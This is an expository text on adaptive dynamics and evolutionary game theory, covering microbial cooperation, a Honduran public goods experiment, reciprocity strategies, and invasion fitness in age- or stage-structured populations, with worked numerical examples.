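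*Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes an experiment in which Gore and colleagues grew cells that produce the enzyme invertase together with a strain that makes none. They kept the cells in shaken liquid, which comes close to a well-mixed population. A producer captures only about 1% of the sugar it releases, and the rest diffuses away to any cell nearby. Making the enzyme also uses up resources. In most cases the two strains settled into a stable mixture.

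*Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) attributes the coexistence to the way growth depends on glucose. One might have expected a prisoner's dilemma, since 99% of the benefit goes to others, but growth rises steeply with the first traces of glucose and then levels off. When producers are rare, the liquid contains almost no glucose, so the 1% that a producer keeps makes a large difference to its growth. Once producers are common, every cell has plenty, and the extra 1% increases a producer's growth by less than making the enzyme reduces it.

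Small changes to the cells can alter the game. For the experiments in *Spatial population expansion promotes the evolution of cooperation* (2013), researchers disabled two genes so that the yeast could not take up sucrose directly. They designed these strains to play a prisoner's dilemma, in which producers have no advantage when rare. We therefore can't identify the game from the species and the enzyme alone.

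The coexistence experiment supports the two-type snowdrift game, but it does not test branching, because the experimenters supplied both types. If invertase production could evolve in small steps, the mixture might persist, as in the splitting game, or merge into a single type, as in the stable game. Wild yeast strains differ in whether they make invertase, as MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) note in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. Branching would produce this difference, but it is weak evidence for branching because strains could also differ because they live in different places. MacLean and colleagues also found that a mixed population can do better than one made up entirely of producers, unlike in the splitting game, where the mixture does worse.

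### Contributions in Honduran villages

The same equations can describe learned behaviour if people copy those who earn more. In simulations by Sasaki and Okada, an individual compares its payoff with that of another chosen at random. If the other earned more, the individual copies the other's investment with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff, and small random changes take the place of mutation. For adaptive dynamics to apply, people must be able to tell who is doing better and copy them closely. They must also experiment in small steps, and rarely enough for one new behaviour to spread before the next appears.

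*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) applied the method to a public goods experiment with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages. Participants played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five. In each round, everyone received 12 lempiras (about half a US dollar) and decided how much to put into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally among the group, so contributors got back 0.4 of each lempira they put in.

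Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. The number of people who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number who gave everything stayed between about 218 and 237. The researchers fitted a statistical model that assigns each player to one of two hidden states in every round. Players gave an average of 4.09 lempiras in the low state and 9.05 in the high state. From one round to the next, 99.1% of players in the low state and 97.4% of those in the high state stayed in the same state. Villages where at least about 60% of players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round usually ended with high contributions, and the others rarely did.

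Papamichalis and colleagues interpret the two paths as evolutionary branching, but the game's monetary payoffs alone cannot produce it. Each further lempira given loses the giver 0.6, whatever the others do, so the monetary selection gradient is −0.6 everywhere. The model therefore adds a satisfaction from giving that grows with the square root of the contribution. This creates a singular strategy, but it is always evolutionarily stable. To turn it into a branching point, the model also assumes that people dislike giving the same amount as the rest of their group gave in the previous round. If satisfaction is just strong enough to put the singular strategy at 5.75 lempiras, a dislike worth only 0.03 lempiras at its strongest is enough, provided it fades within about a lempira of the group's average.

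There is little sign of this dislike in the data. The researchers estimate that when the other members of a group gave one lempira more in one round, a player gave about one lempira more in the next, which looks like conformity. In the first round, 1,064 players already gave less than 6 lempiras and 1,527 gave 6 or more, so the experiment did not show a uniform population dividing. The 60% threshold is also more like a repelling singular strategy, where the outcome depends on the starting point, than a branching point, which a population reaches from either side.

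The experiment is also a poor match for the assumptions about learning. Players saw their group's result and their own earnings, but not what any other member earned, so they could not identify and copy the most successful person. The same five people stayed together, so a player's contribution could influence what the others gave later. The invasion test for one-off encounters leaves out this influence. The study gives good evidence that people settle into lasting high and low levels of giving, but much weaker evidence that adaptive dynamics explains why.

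### What payoffs leave out of the ecology

The models so far treat a higher payoff as faster growth. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, object that the replicator equation makes a strong assumption when it does this. It takes for granted that all types would grow equally fast if they did not interact at all. They call this growth rate without interactions the intrinsic growth rate, r, and they put it back by using the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of interacting species. For two types with numbers n₁ and n₂,

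dn₁/dt = n₁(r₁ + a₁₁n₁ + a₁₂n₂),

and likewise for type 2. Here a₁₂ is the effect of each type 2 individual on the growth of type 1, and the a's together form the payoff table of the game. Which type increases its share then depends on the sign of

(r₁ − r₂)/(n₁ + n₂) + f₁ − f₂,

where f₁ and f₂ are the two types' average payoffs. The replicator equation contains only f₁ − f₂. If the intrinsic growth rates differ and the population is limited in size, the first term can change the outcome.

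In the main example, cooperators get −3 from each other and −5 from defectors, while defectors get 1 from cooperators and −4 from each other. These payoffs are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the replicator equation predicts that cooperators die out. If defectors have an intrinsic growth rate of 1, then on their own they settle at a density of 0.25, where growth and crowding balance. A few cooperators among them grow at a rate of r₁ − 5 × 0.25, where r₁ is the cooperators' intrinsic growth rate. With r₁ = 1 this is −0.25, and the cooperators disappear. But if r₁ is above 1.25 they invade, and since defectors can always invade cooperators, the two types coexist. With r₁ = 2, cooperators make up 37.5% of the population.

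Tarnita and Traulsen argue that it is misleading to call this a prisoner's dilemma, or even to call the two types cooperators and defectors, because those words lead people to expect the cooperators to lose. In their chief example, yeast in a medium with only sucrose, the 1% of sugar that an invertase producer keeps lets it grow faster than a non-producer would under the same conditions. Coexistence was surprising only to people who had labelled invertase production as cooperation and so expected it to collapse.

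For yeast, part of this disagreement comes from how payoffs are counted. A snowdrift game also predicts coexistence if a producer's payoff includes the sugar it keeps. Population density is harder to include in a fixed payoff table, because a change in density alone can reverse which type grows faster. *Feedback between population and evolutionary dynamics* (2013) reports experiments in which both types grew slowly when cells were sparse, and non-producers grew even more slowly than producers. Above a threshold density, both grew fast, and non-producers grew faster.

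Most of this criticism does not apply to adaptive dynamics as a method. The calculation with 1.25 is itself an invasion test, because it uses the growth rate of a rare type among residents that have settled at their own density. Tarnita and Traulsen recommend adaptive dynamics as one alternative to the replicator equation, and suggest that it may suit the study of invertase production, which seems to vary by degree in a wild relative of baker's yeast.

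Their objection does apply when theorists put payoffs in place of growth rates, as in the continuous snowdrift game. Kisdi (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Cheating*, shows when this shortcut is safe. She supposes that an individual's number of offspring is W(P)F(N), where W increases with the payoff P, and F depends on the size N of the resident population. Settled residents exactly replace themselves, so F(N) = 1/W(P(x, x)). In each generation the number of mutants is then multiplied by

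W(P(y, x))/W(P(x, x)),

which is greater than 1 exactly when the mutant's payoff is higher than the residents'. Comparing payoffs therefore gives the right answer if crowding reduces everyone's reproduction by the same factor and investment affects reproduction only through the payoff.

If investment also changes the intrinsic growth rate, the Lotka–Volterra equations give a different selection gradient:

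D(x) = r′(x) + N(x)g(x),

where r′ is the slope of the intrinsic growth rate, N is the resident population's size and g is the slope of the mutant's payoff in its own trait. A payoff model keeps only g. Small mutations don't make the omission harmless. A mutant close to the resident has almost the same intrinsic growth rate, but it also has almost the same payoff, so neither difference can be ignored.

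Suppose g is the slope from the stable game, 2.4 − 4x, and each unit of investment lowers the intrinsic growth rate by 0.8. If we hold N at 1, the singular strategy moves from 0.6 to 0.4. If we hold N at 0.25, the gradient is negative everywhere and investment evolves to zero. For microbes, then, the reliability of a predicted investment level depends on how well the payoff function captures the ecology. The objection matters less for the Honduran study, since Tarnita and Traulsen accept that the replicator equation may be as suitable as any alternative for human social behaviour.

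Their doubt about the word "cooperation" also applies to the continuous snowdrift game, for a different reason. Under the definition West and Griffin use, an act is cooperative only if selection favours it at least partly because it benefits others. In a well-mixed population, the selection gradient at investment x is B′(2x) − C′(x), the investor's own return minus its own cost. The partner receives the same benefit, but this doesn't affect whether the mutant spreads. By this definition, investment in the snowdrift game is a self-interested act that incidentally benefits others. The partner's benefit affects selection only if partners respond to how much help they receive, or are more likely than others to carry the same mutant trait.

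## Can conditional cooperation resist invasion?

In direct reciprocity, the same two individuals meet repeatedly, and helping can benefit the helper because the partner may help in return. The evolving trait is then a rule for responding to the partner, rather than a fixed amount of help. The best-known rule is tit for tat, which copies what the partner did in the previous round.

Nowak and Sigmund (1990), in *The evolution of stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma*, studied reactive strategies, which leave room for chance and error. A player cooperates with probability p if the partner cooperated in the last round, and with probability q if the partner defected. Written as (p, q), tit for tat is (1, 0), unconditional defection is (0, 0), and (1, 0.3) is a "generous" tit for tat that cooperates after 30% of defections. This was some of the earliest work in adaptive dynamics. LaPorte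 and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, credit it with introducing the approach to the study of reciprocity, while Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, trace the adaptive dynamics equation to a paper Hofbauer and Sigmund also published in 1990.

### When responding to the partner pays

Suppose residents with the strategy (p, q) play the donation game for a very large number of rounds, and payoffs are averages per round. Write u for p − q, which measures how strongly a resident responds to its partner. If a mutant cooperates in a fraction z′ of rounds, its resident partner cooperates in a fraction pz′ + q(1 − z′), or q + uz′. The mutant's payoff is therefore

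b(q + uz′) − cz′ = bq + (bu − c)z′.

Each extra act of cooperation costs the mutant c and brings back bu on average. Residents cooperate with each other in a fraction z of rounds, where z = q + uz, so z = q/(1 − u). Putting z in place of z′ gives their payoff, and subtracting it from the mutant's gives the invasion fitness:

(bu − c)(z′ − z).

If p − q is greater than c/b, mutants that cooperate more than the residents can invade. A mutant with a slightly higher p or q does cooperate more, so selection raises both probabilities. If p − q is less than c/b, selection lowers both. The two selection gradients are

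D_p = (bu − c)z/(1 − u²) and D_q = (bu − c)(1 − z)/(1 − u²).

The gradient for p contains z because p only matters after the partner has cooperated. Likewise, the gradient for q contains 1 − z because q only matters after the partner has defected. The divisor 1 − u² appears because the partner responds to any change in the mutant's behaviour, and the mutant then responds to the partner.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. Here are two populations on either side of it:

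| Resident (p, q) | p − q | Cooperation rate z | Return on each act costing 1 | D_p | D_q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 67% | 2.1 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.2 | 37.5% | 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.26 |

The ratio of the two gradients is q/(1 − p), so a population stays the same distance from tit for tat as it evolves, moving along a circular arc centred on (1, 0) in the (p, q) plane. The first population is 0.22 from that point, so it evolves to (1, 0.22). Everyone then cooperates in every round, and the average payoff rises from 1.33 to 2.

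The second population becomes less cooperative, but it stops evolving before it reaches complete defection. Its arc meets the line p − q = 1/3 at about (0.42, 0.09), where both gradients are zero and residents cooperate in only 14% of rounds.

### Drift along the neutral line

On the line p − q = c/b, the factor bu − c is zero, so every mutant gets the same payoff as the residents, bq, however much it cooperates. Selection has no effect there, so only genetic drift changes the population.

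In our example the line runs from (0.33, 0) to (1, 0.67). Below the midpoint at (0.67, 0.33), selection returns a population to the line if it drifts slightly to either side, but does not stop it from drifting along the line. Above the midpoint, selection magnifies any departure from the line. For example, residents at about (0.91, 0.58) cooperate in 86% of rounds, but a small increase in p − q leads to full cooperation, while a small decrease sends the population back to (0.42, 0.09). Two populations that start with the same strategy can therefore end up with very different levels of cooperation by chance alone.

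Drift also matters when everyone cooperates. If p = 1, nobody defects, so q has no effect and can change freely. As long as q is below 1 − c/b, or 0.67 here, no mutant can do better than the residents, however complicated its rule, because always cooperating earns the most against them. Once q drifts above 0.67, unconditional defectors earn more than the residents' payoff of 2 and can invade. *The Calculus of Selfishness* (Sigmund, 2010) describes such a collapse, in which more tolerant strategies replace tit for tat and defectors then replace them.

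The reverse can happen among defectors. If q = 0 and nobody cooperates, p has no effect and can drift upward. If p passes about 0.53, mutants with a higher q can invade, and the population evolves to full cooperation.

Occasional errors expose q to selection, but cooperation can still collapse. Suppose players can cooperate at most 99% of the time after their partner cooperates. Selection now favors forgiveness, because it cuts short the retaliation that follows a mistake, so q rises until the population reaches the neutral line at about (0.99, 0.66). This point is in the half of the line where selection magnifies departures, so if drift carries q slightly further, cooperation falls from 98.5% of rounds to about 1.5%.

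*Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, a lecture on this research, describes a related simulation with 225 strategies that start out equally common. Unconditional defectors do well until they run out of players to exploit. Tit for tat then spreads, and increasingly generous versions replace it. According to the lecture, if the final level of generosity is too high, defectors can return and the cycle can start again.

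### When the benefit depends on a shared resource

The threshold c/b moves if the benefit of cooperation changes. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, let it depend on a shared resource, such as a fish stock, whose level n ranges from 0 when exhausted to 1 when full. The benefit rises from b₀ to b₁ as the resource recovers. The resource changes at the rate

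dn/dt = n(1 − n)(p + q − 1),

so it grows when residents cooperate in more than half of all rounds and shrinks when they cooperate in fewer.

In the one-off version of this model, the resource never becomes full if defection is the better choice at every resource level. With repeated encounters, populations that start close enough to tit for tat evolve towards generous tit for tat, and the resource recovers completely. Other populations may exhaust it.

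Mandal and colleagues then add an institution that rewards players who cooperate with a defector and fines players who defect against a cooperator. They find that exhaustion is possible from at least some starting strategies unless the reward offered when the resource is exhausted exceeds the cost of cooperating, c. This makes sense because almost everyone defects in an exhausted population, so there are few cooperators to defect against and fines are rare. A reward larger than c, however, makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector. A sufficiently large reward prevents complete exhaustion whatever the fine. When the fine is larger than the reward, the result also depends on how far b₀ exceeds c.

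Preventing exhaustion does not guarantee a full resource. In one example, cooperating costs 1, the benefit ranges from 2 to 2.2, and the fine is 1.6 when the resource is exhausted. If the reward is above 1.6, the resource settles at an intermediate level. If the reward is 1.5, the strategies and the resource oscillate indefinitely. In some simulations that could otherwise oscillate, setting the fine at full resource equal to the cost of cooperating always led to a full resource. A fine of this size removes the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Mandal and colleagues conclude that rewards alone may not be enough to sustain cooperation.

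These results come from a model in which the incentives cost the players nothing, so nobody can benefit from the institution while others pay for it. The oscillating example is also an odd illustration of reciprocity, because its two starting populations cooperate at least 80% of the time after a defection but less than 20% of the time after cooperation.

### Remembering both players' moves

Reactive players ignore their own last move. A memory-one strategy takes both moves into account, so it needs four probabilities of cooperating:

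- p_CC after both cooperated
- p_CD after the player cooperated and the partner defected
- p_DC after the player defected and the partner cooperated
- p_DD after both defected

In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) derived the selection gradients for all four cooperation probabilities. They proved that when every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, the gradients are all zero only at "equalizers", strategies against which every opponent gets the same payoff. These equalizers form a two-dimensional neutral surface instead of a line, and drift can move a population across it.

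The cooperation rate only rises or only falls along an evolutionary path with reactive strategies, but it can rise, fall and rise again with memory-one strategies. With the benefit of cooperation set at ten times its cost, LaPorte and colleagues followed evolution from 6,561 evenly spaced starting strategies. About 28% evolved to full cooperation, 21% to full defection and 6% to equalizers. The other 45% ended elsewhere on the boundary, where at least one of a strategy's probabilities is 0 or 1.

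A fully cooperative population has p_CC = 1. The other three probabilities then have no effect among residents, but they determine what happens to a mutant that defects. LaPorte and colleagues worked out which combinations make slightly less cooperative mutants do worse than the residents. Some of these combinations cannot resist very different mutants.

Win-stay, lose-shift, or (1, 0, 0, 1), can do both. It repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Against an unconditional defector it cooperates in every second round, so the defector earns b/2 per round on average, while residents earn b − c with each other. Sigmund shows that it therefore resists defectors if b is more than twice c. It also has some protection against the drift towards tolerance that undermines tit for tat. After a mistaken defection, it keeps defecting against an unconditional cooperator,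 so these cooperators do worse than the residents.

However, win-stay, lose-shift is poor at invading defectors. Sigmund calculated the long-run frequencies of strategies in a population of 100 with b = 2.5c. When win-stay, lose-shift competed only with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, defectors made up 80% of the population. Adding tit for tat, which can invade defectors, raised the share of win-stay, lose-shift to 50%.

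Longer memories make the analysis much harder, because a player that remembers three rounds needs 64 probabilities instead of the four needed for one round. Balabanova and colleagues proved some properties of the dynamics that hold for any length of memory, and *Adaptive dynamics of alternating Prisoner's Dilemma with memory N* (2026) extends this work to partners who take turns.

### A distant mutant that succeeds

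For reactive strategies, unlike memory-one strategies, the formula for invasion fitness applies to mutants however much they differ from the resident. When residents play (0.9, 0.2), for example, an unconditional defector earns only 0.6 while residents earn 1.33.

Suppose the residents play the strategy (1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.9), again with b = 3 and c = 1. They always cooperate with each other and earn 2 per round. A mutant follows the same rule, except that it occasionally defects after mutual cooperation. Its first defection earns 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. Before mutual cooperation resumes, however, it loses an average of 1.41 relative to steady cooperation, because in some rounds both players defect and in others the mutant cooperates while the resident still defects. Each lapse therefore brings a net loss of 0.41, so the mutant cannot invade. Nearby mutants that keep p_CC = 1 behave exactly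 like the residents and are neutral.

An unconditional defector avoids the most expensive part of this sequence because it never cooperates with a resident that is defecting. Residents cooperate with probability 0.7 after it exploits them and 0.9 after mutual defection. If they cooperate in a fraction h of rounds, then

h = 0.7h + 0.9(1 − h),

which gives h = 0.75. The defector earns 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 per round, more than the residents' 2, and invades.

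The weakness is that residents resume cooperation too readily after mutual defection. To keep unconditional defectors from earning more than the residents, a fully cooperative memory-one strategy needs

(1 − p_CD)/p_DD ≥ c/(b − c).

The left side is 0.33 here and the right side is 0.5. Lowering p_DD from 0.9 to below 0.6 would keep unconditional defectors out, and nearby mutants still could not invade. But p_DD has no effect while everyone cooperates, so drift could raise it again.

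The selection gradient cannot reveal this danger, because it compares residents only with mutants that behave almost identically. Whether the danger is real depends on which mutations can occur. A single mutation that disables helping would produce an unconditional defector without the unsuccessful intermediate steps. The assumed mutations also affect how much cooperation evolves in models that allow large changes. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) dropped the usual assumption that any strategy is equally likely to mutate into any other, and found that reciprocal strategies produced less cooperation.

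## How is invasion measured when individuals differ in age or life stage?

Every mutant in the models so far had the same birth and death rates, so those two rates determined whether mutants increased. In most animals and plants, these rates depend on an individual's class, a category such as age, life stage or sex. Mutants may then be increasing among juveniles while declining among adults. The invasion test still works because the classes soon settle into fixed proportions and then grow or shrink together at a single rate, which is the mutant's invasion fitness.

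### One growth rate for several classes

Take a species with juveniles and adults. Each adult produces juveniles at rate b and dies at rate d_A, while each juvenile dies at rate d_J and matures at rate m. If J and A are the numbers of juvenile and adult mutants, then

dJ/dt = bA − (d_J + m)J,

dA/dt = mJ − d_A A.

The rates are constant while mutants are rare, because the residents set them. For the residents, let b = 2 and the other three rates be 1 per year. Half of all juveniles then survive to mature, and an adult has two offspring on average. A newborn's expected number of offspring over its lifetime is therefore R0 = ½ × 2 = 1, so the population replaces itself exactly.

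To find the long-run growth rate r, we look for a mixture of juveniles and adults in which both classes grow at the same rate. For the residents this requires

(2 + r)(1 + r) = 2,

which gives r = 0 or r = −3. These are the eigenvalues of the matrix of rates. The larger one, the dominant eigenvalue, is the long-run growth rate. The other shows how fast an unusual mixture returns to normal, which here means losing 95% of the deviation within a year.

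Suppose a mutant cares for its own offspring. Care lowers the offspring's death rate to 0.8 but also lowers the mutant's birth rate to 1.9. The condition becomes (1.8 + r)(1 + r) = 1.9, and the larger solution is about 0.035. Mutants increase by about 3.5% a year, so care invades.

The same method works for any number of classes. In *Evolutionary Game Theory and the Adaptive Dynamics Approach*, Avila and Mullon describe the version for discrete time steps, where each matrix entry is the expected number of individuals in one class that an individual in another class produces or becomes. The dominant eigenvalue is then a multiplication factor, so mutants can invade only if it is above 1.

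If age is continuous, the Euler–Lotka equation replaces the matrix. Let l(a) be the probability of surviving to age a and b(a) the birth rate at that age. The growth rate r is the solution of

1 = ∫ e^(−ra) l(a) b(a) da.

The exponential term appears because today's parents of age a were born when the population produced fewer newborns than now, if it is growing, or more, if it is shrinking. *The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees* points out that we can usually solve this equation only numerically, even for simple life histories, and it gives little insight into what drives evolution.

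### Reproductive value

For small mutations, a more informative calculation uses two properties of the resident population. One is the stable class distribution, which is the proportion of residents eventually found in each class. In our example, half are juveniles and half are adults. The other is the reproductive value of each class, which is the relative contribution of one of its members to the distant future population. A juvenile has a one-in-two chance of becoming an adult, so its reproductive value is half that of an adult. If we scale the values so that the population average is 1, the reproductive value is 2/3 for a juvenile and 4/3 for an adult.

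Reproductive values also help us avoid mistaking a change in class composition for selection. Lion (2018) notes that the average trait in a population with classes can change even when the trait has no effect on survival or reproduction. Suppose we add 90 mutants that are identical to the residents in every rate. If all 90 are adults, their number rises to 120 before it settles. If all 90 are juveniles, it falls to 60. An experimenter who only counted individuals might conclude that selection favoured the mutant in the first case and opposed it in the second. Weighting each individual by its reproductive value gives a constant total in both cases.

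The same bookkeeping gives the selection gradient. A mutant with the residents' rates would have a constant total reproductive value, so only differences in its rates can make that total grow. If w_ij is the rate at which an individual in class j produces members of class i, a small change in w_ij affects a fraction u_j of the mutants, and each additional member of class i is worth v_i. Adding up all such changes gives

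D = Σ v_i (∂w_ij/∂y) u_j,

where y is the mutant's trait and the sum runs over all pairs of classes. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) uses the same three factors to value each class's contribution.

In the care example, preventing juvenile deaths adds ⅔ × 0.2 × ½ = 0.067 to the growth rate, and producing fewer juveniles subtracts ⅔ × 0.1 × ½ = 0.033. The net gain is 0.033, close to the exact value of 0.035. Most of the difference arises because care keeps more juveniles alive, so juveniles, who benefit from care, make up a larger share of the mutants than of the residents.

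The weights can differ greatly between species. *Toward a unified approach to modelling adaptation among demographers and evolutionary ecologists* (Van de Walle, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) uses five model species that range from fast-living to slow-living. In the slowest, which resembles an albatross or a whale, 95% of adults survive each year. A mutant that loses one percentage point of adult survival would need 20% higher fertility to make up for the loss. In a species more like a small mammal, where only 20% of adults survive each year, 1.25% higher fertility would be enough. The same added risk of death may therefore reduce a helper's fitness much more in one species than in another.

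When the classes are ages, Avila and Mullon write the gradient as

D = (1/T) Σ l(a)[∂b(a)/∂y − v(a+1) ∂μ(a)/∂y],

where T is the mean age at reproduction, μ(a) is the probability of dying at age a, and v(a+1) is the number of offspring that an individual can still expect if it reaches the next age. Effects on birth rates count for less at later ages, because fewer individuals live to express them. Effects on mortality can count for more as an animal approaches maturity, because it then has a better chance of surviving to breed.

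Class differences can also cause branching, because they add a term to M, the second derivative that distinguishes an evolutionarily stable strategy from a branching point. Avila and Mullon show that this term favours branching if a mutation makes its carriers more common in some class and also raises their fitness in that class. In their example, mutants that breed less at age 1 are more likely to reach age 2 and produce more offspring at that age. If individuals compete only with others of their own age, the population can split into one type that breeds at age 1 and dies, and another that breeds only at age 2.

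### Care for one's own offspring or for everyone's

The caring mutant invaded because its own offspring received all the benefit. If all juveniles instead mix in a common nursery and care protects them all equally, a rare mutant's care is spread so thinly that its offspring still die at a rate of almost exactly 1. Caring still reduces the mutant's own reproduction, so its R0 is ½ × 1.9 = 0.95 and its numbers shrink by about 3.4% a year.

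A population in which everyone provided care would grow, but as in the public goods game, this doesn't help a rare mutant. With these numbers, care can invade only if more than half of its effect reaches the mutant's own offspring or other juveniles that carry the mutation, which may happen in clusters of relatives.

Interactions can also change how many individuals are in each class, which can alter selection. *An eco‐evolutionary feedback loop between population dynamics and fighter expression* (Croll, Egas and Smallegange, 2018) models bulb mites, whose males develop as either armed fighters or unarmed scramblers. Fighters can kill other mites. The evolving trait is the fraction of males that become fighters, and the matrix has four classes: zygotes, females, fighters and scramblers. When fighters kill other fighters, being a fighter becomes less advantageous, and both kinds of male persist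 under a wider range of conditions. This effect can disappear if killing also benefits the killer, for instance by providing food.

Croll and colleagues also cite evidence that such feedback matters in real populations. The results of an earlier selection experiment on mites had matched the predictions of a model that ignored changes in population size and structure. When researchers repeated the experiment with overlapping generations, which allowed these changes, some of the mites' evolutionary responses were the opposite of what the model predicted.

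### When R0 agrees with the growth rate

R0 is often easier to calculate than the growth rate r, and in a constant environment either can be used to determine whether a mutant can invade. Metz and Leimar (2011), in *A simple fitness proxy for structured populations with continuous traits*, prove this from the Euler–Lotka equation. The integral in that equation equals R0 when r is zero, and it decreases as r increases. Because the integral must equal 1, r is positive if R0 is above 1 and negative if R0 is below 1. The caring mutant has an R0 of 1.9/1.8, or about 1.056, which is consistent with its positive growth rate.

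Offspring may be born in different classes, for example in good and bad patches of habitat. R0 is then the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix whose entries are the lifetime numbers of offspring that parents born in each class produce in each class. Metz and Leimar show that the determinant of the identity matrix minus this matrix often gives a simpler test. If the determinant is negative, the mutant can invade. A positive determinant does not rule out invasion. For example, if the mutant's R0 is 1.2 in each of two separate patches, the determinant is (1 − 1.2)² = 0.04, even though the mutant grows in both. To show that no mutant can invade, we therefore need a positive determinant for every mutant that small steps could produce, and a check on mutants close to the resident.

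R0 measures growth per generation, so it doesn't show how fast a mutant spreads. In the two-stage example, a fast-living mutant with a birth rate of 4.16 and an adult death rate of 2 has an R0 of 1.04, lower than the caring mutant's 1.056. But it grows by 4.0% a year, compared with 3.5% for the caring mutant, because its generations are shorter. For mutants close to the resident, the annual growth rate is roughly ln(R0) divided by the mean age at reproduction in years. Van de Walle and colleagues similarly found that when selection acted on fertility, all five of their species adapted equally fast per generation, but those with longer generations adapted more slowly per year.

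Agreement between the two measures also depends on the resident population being steady. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) describes a plant whose seeds never die but take time to become adults. Its R0 is the adult birth rate b divided by the adult death rate d, however long maturation takes. With b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, R0 is 2. If seeds mature almost at once, the population grows at 10% a year, but if they take ten years on average, it grows at only 4.1%. In an expanding population the early-maturing type would take over, although both types have the same R0. If b equals d, both growth rates are zero and maturation speed makes no difference.

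### Why the form of crowding matters

Researchers sometimes predict evolution by finding the strategy with the highest r or R0 in an uncrowded environment, rather than by testing a mutant among residents. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, show that the first method works only for certain kinds of crowding. Evolution maximizes r if crowding adds the same amount to everyone's death rate. It maximizes R0 if crowding multiplies every strategy's R0 by the same factor, for instance by reducing all birth rates in the same proportion. In many other cases it maximizes neither.

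Their example is the age at which an animal matures. Waiting longer makes an adult more fertile but increases the risk of dying before it can breed. An animal that matures at age T has a birth rate of T − 1. If every individual has a death rate of 0.25 when there is no crowding, the best age depends on what crowding does:

| Age at maturity | r without crowding | R0 without crowding | Evolution favours this age when crowding |
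|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.21 | 3.1 | raises only juvenile death rates |
| 3.1 | 0.23 | 3.9 | raises all death rates by the same amount |
| 5.0 | 0.19 | 4.6 | reduces all birth rates by the same factor |

Animals that mature at 2.4 have a lower r and a lower R0 than those that mature at 3.1, yet they outcompete them if crowding kills juveniles, because they spend less time as juveniles. This is consistent with the earlier proof, since r and R0 still give the same answer about invasion if we calculate both in the environment that the residents create. If the residents mature at 3.1 and crowding kills juveniles, a mutant that matures at 2.4 has an R0 of about 1.08.

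Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, showed that the quantity evolution maximizes depends on how crowding acts. Counting the offspring of helpers and non-helpers in an uncrowded laboratory may therefore not show which type would win in the wild.

### Investment that changes with age

An animal may help little when it is young and more when it is older. The evolving trait is then a schedule of investment by age, with a selection gradient at each age. Metz, Staňková and Johansson (2015), in *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics for life histories*, calculate this gradient for the share of its energy that an animal spends on reproduction instead of growth. Spending more at one age produces more offspring immediately, but it may increase the animal's risk of dying, and it leaves the animal smaller, which reduces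 later reproduction. The gradient at that age is the sum of these effects on the animal's expected offspring, multiplied by the probability of surviving to that age. At a singular schedule, the effects cancel at every age where the animal divides its energy between reproduction and growth.

Mutations rarely affect just one age. If g(α) is the selection gradient at age α, the schedule x changes at age a in proportion to

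∫ c(a, α) g(α) dα,

where c(a, α) is the covariance between a mutation's effects at the two ages. Investment at one age can therefore change because selection acts at another.

With a single trait, mutations affect only the speed of evolution towards a singular strategy. With a schedule, they can determine whether evolution gets there at all. Suppose individuals make one investment when young and another when old, and let x₁ and x₂ be the distances of these investments from a singular schedule. Suppose the selection gradients are

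D₁ = −x₁ + 3x₂ and D₂ = −x₂,

so that helping when young is more advantageous if older residents help more. If mutations affect the two ages independently, x₂ returns to zero and x₁ follows. Now let the effects have equal variances and a correlation ρ, so that x₁ changes in proportion to D₁ + ρD₂ and x₂ in proportion to D₂ + ρD₁. If older individuals help slightly too much, selection strongly favours more help from the young, and the mutations that provide it also increase help from the old. When ρ is above 2/3, the population spirals away from the singular schedule, even though selection itself is unchanged.

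A combination of traits is strongly convergence stable if populations approach it whatever the correlations between mutations. For a single trait, convergence stability required M < R. For several traits, M and R become matrices, and Metz and Leimar require R − M to be positive definite. In our example, the condition fails because the coefficient 3 is too large. With a coefficient between −2 and 2, the population would approach the singular schedule whatever the correlation.

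Leimar (2009), in *Multidimensional convergence stability*, also considered a stricter standard, in which populations must approach the equilibrium through any possible sequence of small successful mutations. He found that, except in simplified models, no equilibrium of several traits generally meets this standard, while many more meet the weaker condition of strong convergence stability. Even the weaker condition doesn't cover ants, bees and wasps, which include some of the most cooperative animals. Their females have two sets of chromosomes but their males have only one, so a new mutation changes the two sexes by different amounts once it has spread. In 2011, Metz and Leimar described the condition for such species as an open problem.

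### Residents whose numbers fluctuate

Resident populations may cycle, vary with the weather or fluctuate chaotically rather than settle at a steady size. If all individuals belong to one class, *Resident-invader dynamics of similar strategies in fluctuating environments* defines invasion fitness as the mutant's growth rate averaged over a long time. With several classes, *How Should We Define ‘Fitness’ for General Ecological Scenarios?* (Metz, Nisbet and Geritz, 1992) uses the dominant Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run growth rate from applying each year's matrix in turn. In a constant environment, this is the logarithm of the dominant eigenvalue.

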